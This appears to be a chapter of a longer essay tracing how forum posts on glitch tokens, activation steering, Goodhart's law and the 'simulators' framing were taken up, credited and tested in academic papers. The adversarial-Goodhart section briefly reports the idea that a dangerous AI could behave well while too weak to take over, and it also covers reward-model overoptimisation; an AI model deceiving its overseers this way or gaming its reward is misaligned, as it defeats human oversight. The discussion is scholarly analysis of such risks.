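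Tang and colleagues also report much higher rates. They classify 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B as glitch tokens, about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, fails to spell it or miscounts its letters. Language models often misspell ordinary words and miscount their letters, because they receive whole tokens rather than letters. One of the paper's examples is "rastructure", which Rumbelow and Watkins would probably have called merely confused. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many tokens are untrained, though it is a reasonable measure of how many are unreliable.

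GlitchPatch repairs glitch tokens by changing the input and leaves the model unchanged. It searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and passes the tests, then substitutes that sequence whenever the glitch token appears. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones. The more obvious fix is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer splits the string into smaller pieces. In Llama, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but increased the total number, because BPE builds some normal tokens out of glitch tokens. For example, it builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

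The repair's success fits the forum's explanation, since the text stays the same and only its tokens change. But it isn't a clean test, because splitting a word into shorter pieces should make the word easier to spell even if the original token was well trained.

### How the papers credit the post

Land and Bartolo cite two of the forum posts, along with a 2023 blog post by Martin Fell, as earlier work on identifying the tokens, and their title alludes to the most famous token. They correctly claim that their automated methods, which work across many models, are new. The forum post had shown that the failure existed, guessed its cause correctly and listed the affected tokens for one vocabulary. It did not give a general detection method or rates for other models.

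Later work assigns credit less clearly. Tang and colleagues cite Land and Bartolo for the existence of glitch tokens and again among the "early studies" that used repetition tests, although Rumbelow and Watkins had run such a test on a whole vocabulary a year earlier. The paper on steganography and watermarking attributes the first comprehensive investigation to the 2024 GlitchHunter study. That is defensible if "comprehensive" means covering several models and including a taxonomy of symptoms, but it leaves out the original discovery. The documentation for a software package, Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, mistakenly credits Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* to Rumbelow and Watkins.

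Some of what Rumbelow and Watkins reported had been noticed before. An earlier LessWrong post on GPT-2's embeddings had described a crowded region of odd tokens and guessed that they were common in the tokenizer's training text but not in the model's. On 2 February 2023, three days before *SolidGoldMagikarp* appeared, a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), invited readers to try to get GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and credited another user with the token. Rumbelow and Watkins date their find to mid-January, so the thread may have drawn on word of it or may reflect a separate discovery.

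## Activation steering: a post, its preprint and the question of earlier work

On 13 May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues posted *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* on LessWrong. They had changed what the largest GPT-2 model wrote by recording its activations on one piece of text and adding them to its activations on another. They later named this activation addition. It is a form of activation steering, which means controlling a model by changing its activations while it runs. *Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists the post with 439 points and 98 comments. Some commenters disputed whether the idea was new.

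*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the preprint that came out of the post, lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers, Lisa Thiergart at MIRI, Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic and Ulisse Mini at MATS. The MATS website's entry for the paper lists Thiergart, Udell and Mini as alumni. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported one of the sparse autoencoder researchers, funded the work with a grant. Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol joined later to turn the post into a paper.

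### Adding one text's activations to another's

The method needs two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each one, records the residual stream just before a chosen layer, and subtracts the second record from the first. The result is the steering vector. The researcher then runs the model on an ordinary prompt, adds a multiple of the steering vector when the computation reaches the same layer, and lets the model finish. At token position *i*, the new activation is

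*new hᵢ = hᵢ + c · (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)*

where *h* comes from the ordinary prompt, *h⁺* and *h⁻* come from the two steering prompts, and *c* is a number the researcher picks, called the injection coefficient. Nothing is trained. The steering prompts are usually shorter than the ordinary one, so the addition touches only the first few positions.

The post explains the arithmetic using one number at each position instead of 1,600. Suppose the prompt " wedding" gives −10 at the marker that opens every text and 36 at the word itself. Adding these to the activations for "I love dogs" changes the marker and the word "I", and a coefficient of 2 would add −20 and 72. When the activations for one prompt are subtracted from those for another, the difference at the first position is zero, because the model has processed only the opening marker there and computes −10 for both prompts.

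One of the post's examples uses the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued "you're a coward." With "Love" minus "Hate" added before layer 6 at a coefficient of 5, the continuation was "you're a wonderful person", followed by a wish to be with that person. "Hate" is two tokens in GPT-2 and "Love" is one, so the group padded "Love" with a space to match the lengths. Another vector, "Dragons live in Berkeley" minus "People live in Berkeley", produced text about a person who had moved to Berkeley for the weather and needed help with a dragon collection. The group showed the best of three completions for most examples, and the best of thirty for the one that opened the post.

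The post describes several failed attempts. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced text that was not very loving. The group spent an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 write in French and found none. With "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", the model kept writing in English and wrote that "The 'appelle' is a mare." A commenter later got French by using sentences that began in English and switched partway. Steering could make the model mention a subject but not obey a conditional instruction. When the group tried to make it follow the word "goose" with "AAAAHHHH", it wrote an ordinary paragraph about geese in New York.

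The group could not fully explain how the size of the coefficient affected the results. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 is about as long as a normal activation, so with a coefficient of 10 it makes up roughly ten elevenths of what the next layer receives at those positions. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each step, so even a coefficient of 2,000 gave coherent text. But with a wedding vector at the same layer and a coefficient of 100, the model stopped producing coherent text.

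The group tested whether the method merely amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual. Activations recorded before layer 2 worked better, but still less well than those from layer 20, even when scaled up to the same length. So the layers in between contribute much of the effect. Adding a random vector of the same length as the anger vector made no visible difference, which suggests that the direction matters and that GPT-2 tolerates a good deal of noise.

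Another experiment puzzled the group, and a reader solved it. Turner wanted to know what would happen if they added only the first part of the wedding vector and left the remaining numbers at zero. He gave 75% odds that this would fail, because cutting a vector in half ought to point it somewhere else entirely. Instead the completions grew more wedding-themed fairly smoothly as the share increased. A commenter who works with high-dimensional geometry pointed out that a truncated vector stays close to the original, while two unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions are almost always near a right angle. If the vector's length is spread evenly over its coordinates, the angle is given by

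*cos(angle) = √(share of the coordinates kept)*

Keeping half gives 45°. The commenter, working in their head, said 60°, and warned that the figures might be off, but the explanation holds.

### The argument about related work

The authors wrote that they were "not the first" to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual stream, but they claimed to be the first to do it without machine optimisation, meaning without adjusting the vector step by step to reduce some error. They discussed earlier work in an appendix.

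A commenter called Dan H asked whether posts like this could have more thorough related-work sections, and mentioned ten or more references as the usual standard. The post's section cited 14 papers, some of them in footnotes, but ambiguous formatting had led him to think it ended after two. Turner's group fixed the formatting and added headings.

His other complaint survived the correction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Ludwig Schmidt and coauthors, had been public since December 2022, and the post gave it one sentence in a footnote. Its method fine-tunes a model on a task and then subtracts the original weights:

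*task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before*

Adding the task vector to the weights strengthens the ability, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Dan H asked how much it mattered that one method changed weights and the other activations, and wanted an experiment comparing them. One reader had called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Dan H asked how well the community could notice progress that nobody had posted on the Alignment Forum, if academics had published a similar idea five months earlier. NLP researchers have made the same complaint more broadly.

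Turner replied that the two methods were very different because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning. Another commenter added that activation addition needs only a single pass over a tiny amount of text, so it takes orders of magnitude less compute. Dan H accepted the point about efficiency and asked whether activation addition performed worse. No one in the thread gave a measurement that answered his question.

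A second critic, who also found the post hard to distinguish from the task vector paper, argued at more length that the post had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use. Researchers can find a direction by training or averaging, apply it to weights or activations, and work with images or text, and the critic considered these variations on one theme. The critic added that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent, and thought phrases such as "a new way of interacting with LLMs" would mislead readers who did not know the literature.

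For a simple classifier that last claim is exactly right. Suppose the classifier scores an activation *h* as *w·h*, starts from *w* = 0, and trains with the standard logistic loss on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With a learning rate of *η*, its first step gives

*w = (η/4) · (average positive h − average negative h)*

This points in the same direction as a steering vector built from the averages. But the argument doesn't apply to earlier methods that run gradient descent through the language model's later layers to its output, because one step of that descent is not a subtraction.

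Turner thanked the critic and expected the comment to improve both the post and the coming paper. Others thought the critics were applying the wrong standard. One participant suggested thinking of a LessWrong post as "submitting to a journal" rather than publishing a finished paper, so that a comment about a missing comparison is like a referee's report. The participant conceded that LessWrong does a poor job of marking which work is finished.

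The comparison fits part of what happened well. Knowledgeable readers objected, the authors revised the text, and the later preprint has a table that sorts earlier work by whether a method changes weights or activations and by how it gets its vector, the distinctions the critics had drawn. But a journal editor can hold a paper back until its authors answer the referees, and nobody could do that here. When Turner and colleagues wrote the work up, they still left fine-tuning out of their experiments, explaining that they wanted to consider lighter interventions.

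### How the other methods get their vectors

Adding a difference of averages was an established technique for image models. In 2016 Tom White described a "smile vector", the average activation for smiling faces minus the average for other faces. Adding it made a generated face smile, and computing it needed no optimisation beyond training the image model. White found that the sets of faces had to be balanced by gender, or the vector also made faces less masculine. Activation addition uses the same subtraction on a language model, with one pair of prompts instead of many pictures.

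For language models, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) built the Plug and Play Language Model, which uses a separate attribute model, such as a small classifier for positive sentiment. At each new token it measures how the stored activations *H* would have to change for the attribute to become more likely, and moves them that way:

*change in H ← change in H + α · (gradient of log p(attribute | H + change in H))*

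Here *α* sets the step size. The method computes a new change for every token, using a gradient each time, so it produces no reusable vector.

Subramani and colleagues (2022) came closest to the post. They froze a small GPT-2, added a random vector *z* to its residual stream, and used gradient descent to adjust *z* until the model produced a chosen sentence:

*z = the vector that maximises log p(chosen sentence | z)*

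The model then reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting these vectors, so they were already both adding vectors to the model's activations and doing arithmetic with them. But each vector needed its own optimisation run, whereas Turner's group found most of theirs within minutes.

Li and colleagues (2023) called their method inference-time intervention. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, to find the heads whose activations best separated true statements from false ones. They then shifted those heads' activations in the truthful direction at every position as the model generated text. The shift can be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, much like a steering vector. The method needs dozens of labelled examples,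 while activation addition needs two prompts.

Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering* in October 2023. One of their methods runs many pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and uses principal component analysis to find the direction shared by the differences in activations. Another computes the difference in activations between two prompted versions of each input while the model runs, which is closer to activation addition. A third uses optimisation to train small additions to the weights that produce the desired activations.

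Turner and colleagues describe Li's method as an independent development and say Zou's work followed theirs. Whether Li's method should be described that way depends on what counts as publication. One participant in the thread had argued that priority should go to the first standard-sized paper on arXiv, because otherwise everyone would rush out fragments. Li's paper appeared there in June 2023, three or four weeks after the post and about two months before Turner's preprint. Li therefore came first under that rule, but Turner came first if the post counts as publication.

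### A claim that grew and then shrank

The first version of the preprint, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), went on arXiv in August with the subtitle *Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. By then the group had dropped its original name for the method, "algebraic value editing", because it found the name too theory-laden. The paper replaced many of the post's striking samples with systematic tests.

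One test used OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The group sampled 300,000 documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and measured

*perplexity ratio = perplexity with the wedding vector / perplexity without it*

A ratio below 100% means steering made the text easier to predict. The ratio stayed near 100% for documents without wedding words and fell to about 96% where those words made up 3% of the text. In a separate test, steering at the best layer made GPT-2 mention weddings in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

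The other main test measured side effects on general knowledge. ConceptNet supplies sentences with a missing last word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". For each of 29,774 sentences, the group checked whether the right word was among the model's *K* most probable choices, for many values of *K*. The results with and without steering were almost identical.

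These results are reassuring about a mild intervention. The running example was one wedding vector with a coefficient of 1, while the post's more dramatic examples mostly used coefficients between 3 and 15. The post reported that wedding coefficients above 3 at layer 16 began to damage the model, and its authors thought some of their own demonstrations had probably done so. The ConceptNet results are therefore weak evidence about the examples that made the method popular.

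A later revision changed the title to *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and added Juan Vazquez of Arb Research as an author. It dates from April 2024 or later, because it tests Llama 3. Turner and colleagues make a much bigger claim in this version, that steering achieves state-of-the-art results at reducing toxic text and at turning negative reviews positive. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best rival method reached 0.122.

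The sentiment claim was weaker than it looked because the comparison mixed the effect of the method with the effect of a newer model. Activation addition on Llama 3 changed negative reviews to positive in 66.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the leading rival, PREADD. But the PREADD figure came from the older OPT model, on which activation addition succeeded in only 56.4% of cases. There was still a case for steering, since PREADD's text was far less fluent.

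The group then withdrew the claim. *Activation Addition*, a page on Leech's website, reproduces the version prepared for ICLR 2025, whose abstract states that the method "does not achieve SOTA", meaning state of the art. This version tested activation addition and its rivals on the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On one set of toxic prompts steering lowered toxicity by 20%, against 29% for the best method. On text from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board, it managed 6% against 37%, and the output became much less fluent. The sentiment results include a comparison with prompting:

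| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.207 | 17.2 | 0.200 | 18.5 |
| Prompting | 0.265 | 17.9 | 0.246 | 18.4 |
| Activation addition | 0.395 | 29.2 | 0.349 | 29.3 |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | 0.471 | 17.0 | 0.459 | 17.5 |

The first and third columns of figures give the share of reviews whose sentiment the method reversed. Disfluency is the perplexity of the resulting text, so lower is better. Steering reversed sentiment more often than prompting but produced less fluent text. Language model arithmetic, which combines the outputs of several trained models, was better on both measures.

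The group seems to have submitted the work to both ICML and ICLR. The acknowledgments in the 2024 revision thank an anonymous ICML reviewer, and Leech's publication list links to an ICLR page on OpenReview. The list still classes the paper as a preprint, which suggests that neither conference accepted it. Citations to "Turner et al. 2023" can therefore refer to any of several texts with different titles, author lists and claims. The later text makes more modest claims and is the better guide to the method, and its comparisons are close to those Dan H had predicted any serious venue would require.

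### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Turner's preprint, passed peer review and was accepted as a long paper by the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conference in NLP. It builds on a LessWrong post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, which Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, posted in August 2023, the same month as Turner's preprint. Turner is the last author of the conference paper, so the extension came from the same circle of researchers.

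Contrastive activation addition replaces the single pair of prompts with a large set. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one that shows a behaviour, such as making up facts, and one that does not. The steering vector is

*v = average over all pairs of (h for the answer with the behaviour − h for the answer without it)*

With a single pair, the difference also includes incidental features of the two prompts, such as their length or particular words. Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel these and leave the behaviour. In a footnote to the original post, Turner's group had listed averaging as something they had not tried. Rimsky and colleagues also add the vector at every position after the user's prompt instead of the first few, with a positive coefficient to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it.

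"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, a model already trained to be a helpful assistant, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. It reported that steering changed the model's behaviour substantially, reduced its general ability only slightly, and still had an effect when added to fine-tuning or a carefully written system prompt. Steering therefore supplements the usual methods rather than replacing them.

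Follow-up studies found steering less dependable. Tan and colleagues, at NeurIPS 2024, reported that the effect of contrastive activation addition varied widely from input to input, and that on some inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* brought the criticism back to the Alignment Forum, discussing this and other work from the academic groups KASL and UCL DARK. It argues that many steering methods look good mainly because their inventors test them on datasets made for the purpose, and that they often fail elsewhere.

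In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, an ICLR workshop paper, Hao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that contrastive steering worked reliably only on inputs like those used to build the vector. Using more than about 80 examples brought little gain, and steering raised the model's perplexity, though less in larger models. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (ACL 2025), tested three other techniques on up to 36 models and found that the results varied a great deal. One of the techniques was DoLa, the method for reducing factual errors that resembles the logit lens. The paper did not test activation addition, so its result shows a problem with steering research in general, where inventors often report on only a handful of models.

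### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did badly, also gave the clearest comparison of steering with the ordinary alternatives. Its creators gave two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model, a set of instructions and asked each method to work a particular concept into the replies. Another language model marked every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

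*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a steering vector that makes the model mention weddings in every sentence but ignore the question scores 0. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2.

Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, did best, followed by fine-tuning. Vectors made by subtracting averages, the closest equivalent of contrastive activation addition, were well behind. They did much better at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept can evidently be mediocre for steering. AxBench also proposed a steering method with a trained vector, which came considerably closer to fine-tuning. This supports Dan H's suspicion that skipping optimisation makes steering less effective.

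This seems to conflict with the ICLR version of Turner's paper, where steering beat prompting at reversing sentiment. A likely reason is that AxBench used models trained to follow instructions. A model without that training often continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out, so prompting works less well.

AxBench does not rule out one argument for steering. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Prompting may fail to make it write eloquent mathematics, because nothing in its training suggests that such text exists, but activating both abilities at once might work. AxBench tested concepts that anyone can put into words, which suits prompting. Testing the argument would require a behaviour that steering can produce and no prompt can, and neither the post nor the preprint demonstrates one.

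Academic interest in steering did not depend on its outperforming other methods in these comparisons. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, covers the field under the name Zou's group gave it, representation engineering. Interpretability researchers also use activation edits to check their explanations, as Anthropic's team did with the J-lens directions for soccer and rugby. The edits serve that purpose even though a prompt could have produced the same answer more easily.

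## Goodhart's law and simulators: two conceptual posts in academic papers

Some forum posts offer a classification or a metaphor rather than an experiment, so academics can adopt their terms without testing anything. Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure can fail under Goodhart's law became a preprint in 2018, and papers still cite it in 2026. In 2022 the pseudonymous janus argued in *Simulators* that a language model simulates characters and is not itself one of them. A paper in *Nature* adopted the idea a year later.

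### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Alignment researchers worry about this because training usually maximises a score that only stands in for what the designers want.

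Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. He wrote *V* for the true goal and *U* for the proxy measured in its place. The basketball examples below appear in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the preprint. Readers had suggested several of them in the comments on Garrabrant's post.

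*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy contains noise, *X*:

*U = V + X*

Picking the case with the highest *U* favours a high *V*, but it also favours lucky noise. If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the best estimate of the true value is

*expected V = U · (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X)*

With equal variances, a case that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true value of 2. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in the example is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. The option with the highest *U* is still the best choice here, but its true value tends to be lower than its score.

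*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high values of the proxy come from unusual situations where the old relationship fails. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gave a geometric example. Suppose that *U* and *V* are correlated, but that every possible case satisfies

*U² + V² ≤ 25*

A case with *U* = 4 can have a *V* as high as 3. At *U* = 4.9, *V* can't exceed about 1, and at the maximum *U* of 5, *V* must be zero. Mild selection for *U* therefore tends to improve *V*, while extreme selection pushes it toward zero.

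*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* means that someone sets a variable instead of merely observing it,

*E[V | U = u] ≠ E[V | do(U = u)]*

The left side is the average *V* among cases where *U* equals *u*, and the right side is the average *V* after someone sets *U* to *u*. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practising. Garrabrant struggled to find realistic examples and admitted that most of his, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious.

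*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with a different goal, *W*. Once that party knows the proxy, *U*, it has a reason to make high *U* coincide with high *W* instead of high *V*. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. Garrabrant thought that a dangerous AI could similarly behave well while it was too weak to take over.

### What Manheim added

David Manheim, then working on a dissertation, had already written about Goodhart's law on a blog and discussed it with Garrabrant in person. He commented under the post that the adversarial type was the only one Goodhart might have meant, and that its dynamics were more complicated than the post allowed. He suggested formalising it. This led to Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), last revised in February 2019.

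The preprint describes a "regulator" who cannot see the true goal and so keeps only the states of a system where a metric exceeds a threshold. The preprint then divides three of Garrabrant's types into cases.

Extremal Goodhart can arise from an oversimplified model or from a change of regime. For example, suppose the goal *V* depends on the metric *U* as *V = U − 0.01·U²*. Someone who has only seen values of *U* up to 10 will find that *V* is nearly equal to *U*, and may leave the squared term out of the model. But *V* peaks at *U* = 50 and is back to zero at *U* = 100. In a change of regime, the relationship switches at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

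Causal Goodhart has three cases, depending on whether the regulator acts on a shared cause of goal and metric, on a step between them, or on the metric directly. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking changes a shared cause of their scores on two tests, so one score becomes a poorer guide to the other. A teacher who alters the grades manipulates the metric. When the regulator misunderstands the causes but only selects among existing states, the preprint classes the failure as regressional or extremal instead.

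Most of the new material concerns adversaries. Cobra effects, which a commenter had also suggested adding to the post, arise when the regulator pays others to improve the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In another case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call Campbell's law, nobody pays the adversary at all:

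*regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X*

*agent's metric = agent's goal · X*

Suppose *X* averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal. At first the agent's metric has no correlation with its goal, because a higher goal value raises the product when *X* is positive and lowers it when *X* is negative. But the regulator then keeps only states where its own metric is high, and in those *X* is mostly positive. Among the states that remain, a high value of the agent's metric does indicate a high value of the agent's goal. The agent has used the regulator's selection to get what it wants. (The preprint claims that the initial correlation is zero whatever the average of *X*, but this is true only if the average is zero.)

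Forum readers continued to criticise the categories. One objected that "adversarial" was too broad and was defined by who acts, while the others were defined by statistics. The preprint partly concedes this, since its adversaries cause harm through the regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms. Manheim responded to similar criticism in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* by saying the preprint had been clear that the adversarial type needed more work.

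### The cost of conversion

In the forum discussion where Nanda reported arXiv's refusals of the grokking post, someone suggested that a post which took less than 300 hours of work probably didn't belong on arXiv. Manheim replied in August 2022 that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had taken much less than that to write, although the thinking behind it had taken much more. He estimated that the comments and discussion took about 50 hours, and that extending the argument to points where he disagreed, typesetting it, drawing diagrams and polishing took about another 100, divided between himself, Garrabrant and the people who helped edit.

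The time spent on the other conceptual post in the discussion is better recorded. Issa Rice wrote about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours. Rice logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim, who also worked on the conversion, thought he had added 20 to 60 hours, and said he was surprised that the total was probably closer to 150. The conversion took at least four times as long as the writing, though the estimate for the writing leaves out Rice's earlier reading and thinking for another project.

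Manheim thought much of this time was well spent, because the extra writing, figures and citations improved the work. He did not think the more scholarly style or his struggles with margins and diagram code added anything. He had pushed for the Goodhart preprint himself and considered the exposure "very worthwhile", noting seven citations in the first year and about 50 since. The agent foundations paper got less attention, but he valued it as a more authoritative reference for the arguments.

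Apart from the 89 hours, these figures are Manheim and Rice's estimates from memory, but they suggest that Nanda's $200 for typesetting covered a small part of the work usually involved in conversion.

### How papers use the taxonomy

The earliest uses came from within the alignment field. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) adopted "regressional Goodharting" as a technical term, citing Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint from the same year. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, restated all four types and judged extremal Goodhart more worrying than regressional Goodhart. Bayesian statistics can correct for the regressional type, at least in principle, but the extremal type is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

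Researchers with other interests have mostly used the taxonomy as background. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four types and their subcategories, then presents case studies of real metrics and ways to limit the harm they do. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits the preprint with categorising the law, and credits others with measuring it in a machine learning system and formalising it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the preprint in one sentence for the general idea that optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. It cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues and an experiment by Gao and colleagues as evidence that this happens.

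The experiment by Gao and colleagues is the best case that the taxonomy did more than supply names. They used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller models to imitate it and optimised a language model against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. They discussed the result using Garrabrant's four types and attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. But the experiment wasn't designed to test whether the four mechanisms are distinct or whether there are others.

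Mathematical papers have classified Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. This result affects the simplest part of Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, the regressional model. That model assumes normally distributed noise, which makes huge errors very rare, so more selection always helps a little. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scores may be almost entirely error, and selection can stop helping even though the formula is still *U = V + X*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also uses its own categories, and cites both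 Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper.

### What *Simulators* claimed

janus posted *Simulators* on 2 September 2022 while working at Conjecture, the company behind the first sparse autoencoder report. Alignment researchers had long discussed a few imagined types of advanced AI. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out commands. GPT-3 could imitate all of these, but janus argued that it was none of them. As Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, an essay about the post, points out, this was just before ChatGPT, which hides the strangeness of the underlying model behind a consistent assistant.

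A model such as GPT-3 learns only to predict the next token. To generate text, a program repeatedly samples from its predictions:

*next token ~ P(next token | text so far)*

and adds the result to the text. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. If a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, although they governed every movement of the student's pen. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may show that the prompt produced an ignorant character, and another prompt might produce a better informed one. janus called the model the simulator and the characters simulacra.

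Several claims followed from this. One was that a model trained only on prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own. Another was that this kind of training does not push the model to make its text easier to predict, because the model never generates text during training.

One critic in the comments thought the central thesis was wrong because predicting a text can be harder than re-enacting how it was written. A web page might give the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. A defender replied that the critic had misread the thesis. On the defender's reading, the model simulates the text itself, and the thesis doesn't require it to simulate the world step by step internally.

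A more specific claim did not hold up. janus had cited the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act from recorded behaviour, as proof that a predictor can outdo its examples. The model had supposedly reached state-of-the-art results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that training on random data gave 4% of the performance of training on expert data.

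In a later comment, janus wrote that the post "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that its contribution was to introduce words for them. Another reader also thought it was obvious at first, but later found that having the name made it much easier to say what was wrong with other people's accounts of GPT.

### Andreas tests a similar idea

In December 2022 Jacob Andreas of MIT published *Language Models as Agent Models*, which made a similar argument that other researchers could test. Andreas (2022) claimed that language models sometimes infer approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and that these representations affect what the models write next. He did not cite *Simulators*. He thanked reviewers for EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, for comments on early versions. The 2022 conference took submissions in June,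 so a draft probably existed before janus's post.

Andreas began with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even contradictions. A good predictor should work out who is writing:

*P(next statement | text) = sum over author types of P(type | text) · P(next statement | type)*

Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap. After one statement from A, the author is twice as likely to be an A-believer as to be someone who believes everything, who would have drawn from a set twice as large. After five statements from A and none from B, the odds are 32 to 1.

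Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 documents of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the documents it then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the other 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth statement identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible on the assumptions above. Authors who believe everything make up a third of the total, and one in 16 of them will draw all five statements from the same set by chance, so even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about 2% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A documents, it generated A-type output 89% of the time.

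For models trained on real text, Andreas relied on published experiments. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron's value controlled the tone of the text. Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty, after which the model never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. On questions that people often get wrong, a prompt describing a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The prompting result shows only that behaviour depends on the prompt, but the other two experiments also support the claim that a model's internal representations affect what it writes. Andreas also listed failures and described the evidence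 as narrow slices of belief and intention.

### The role-play paper

Five months later Murray Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, of EleutherAI, used janus's terms directly in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). The May 2023 preprint cites janus's post twice, for describing a chatbot as "a superposition of simulacra" and for the idea of a model as a simulator that can generate endless characters. The reference list gives the post's date and web address, and also includes a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo. *Nature* published the paper in November.

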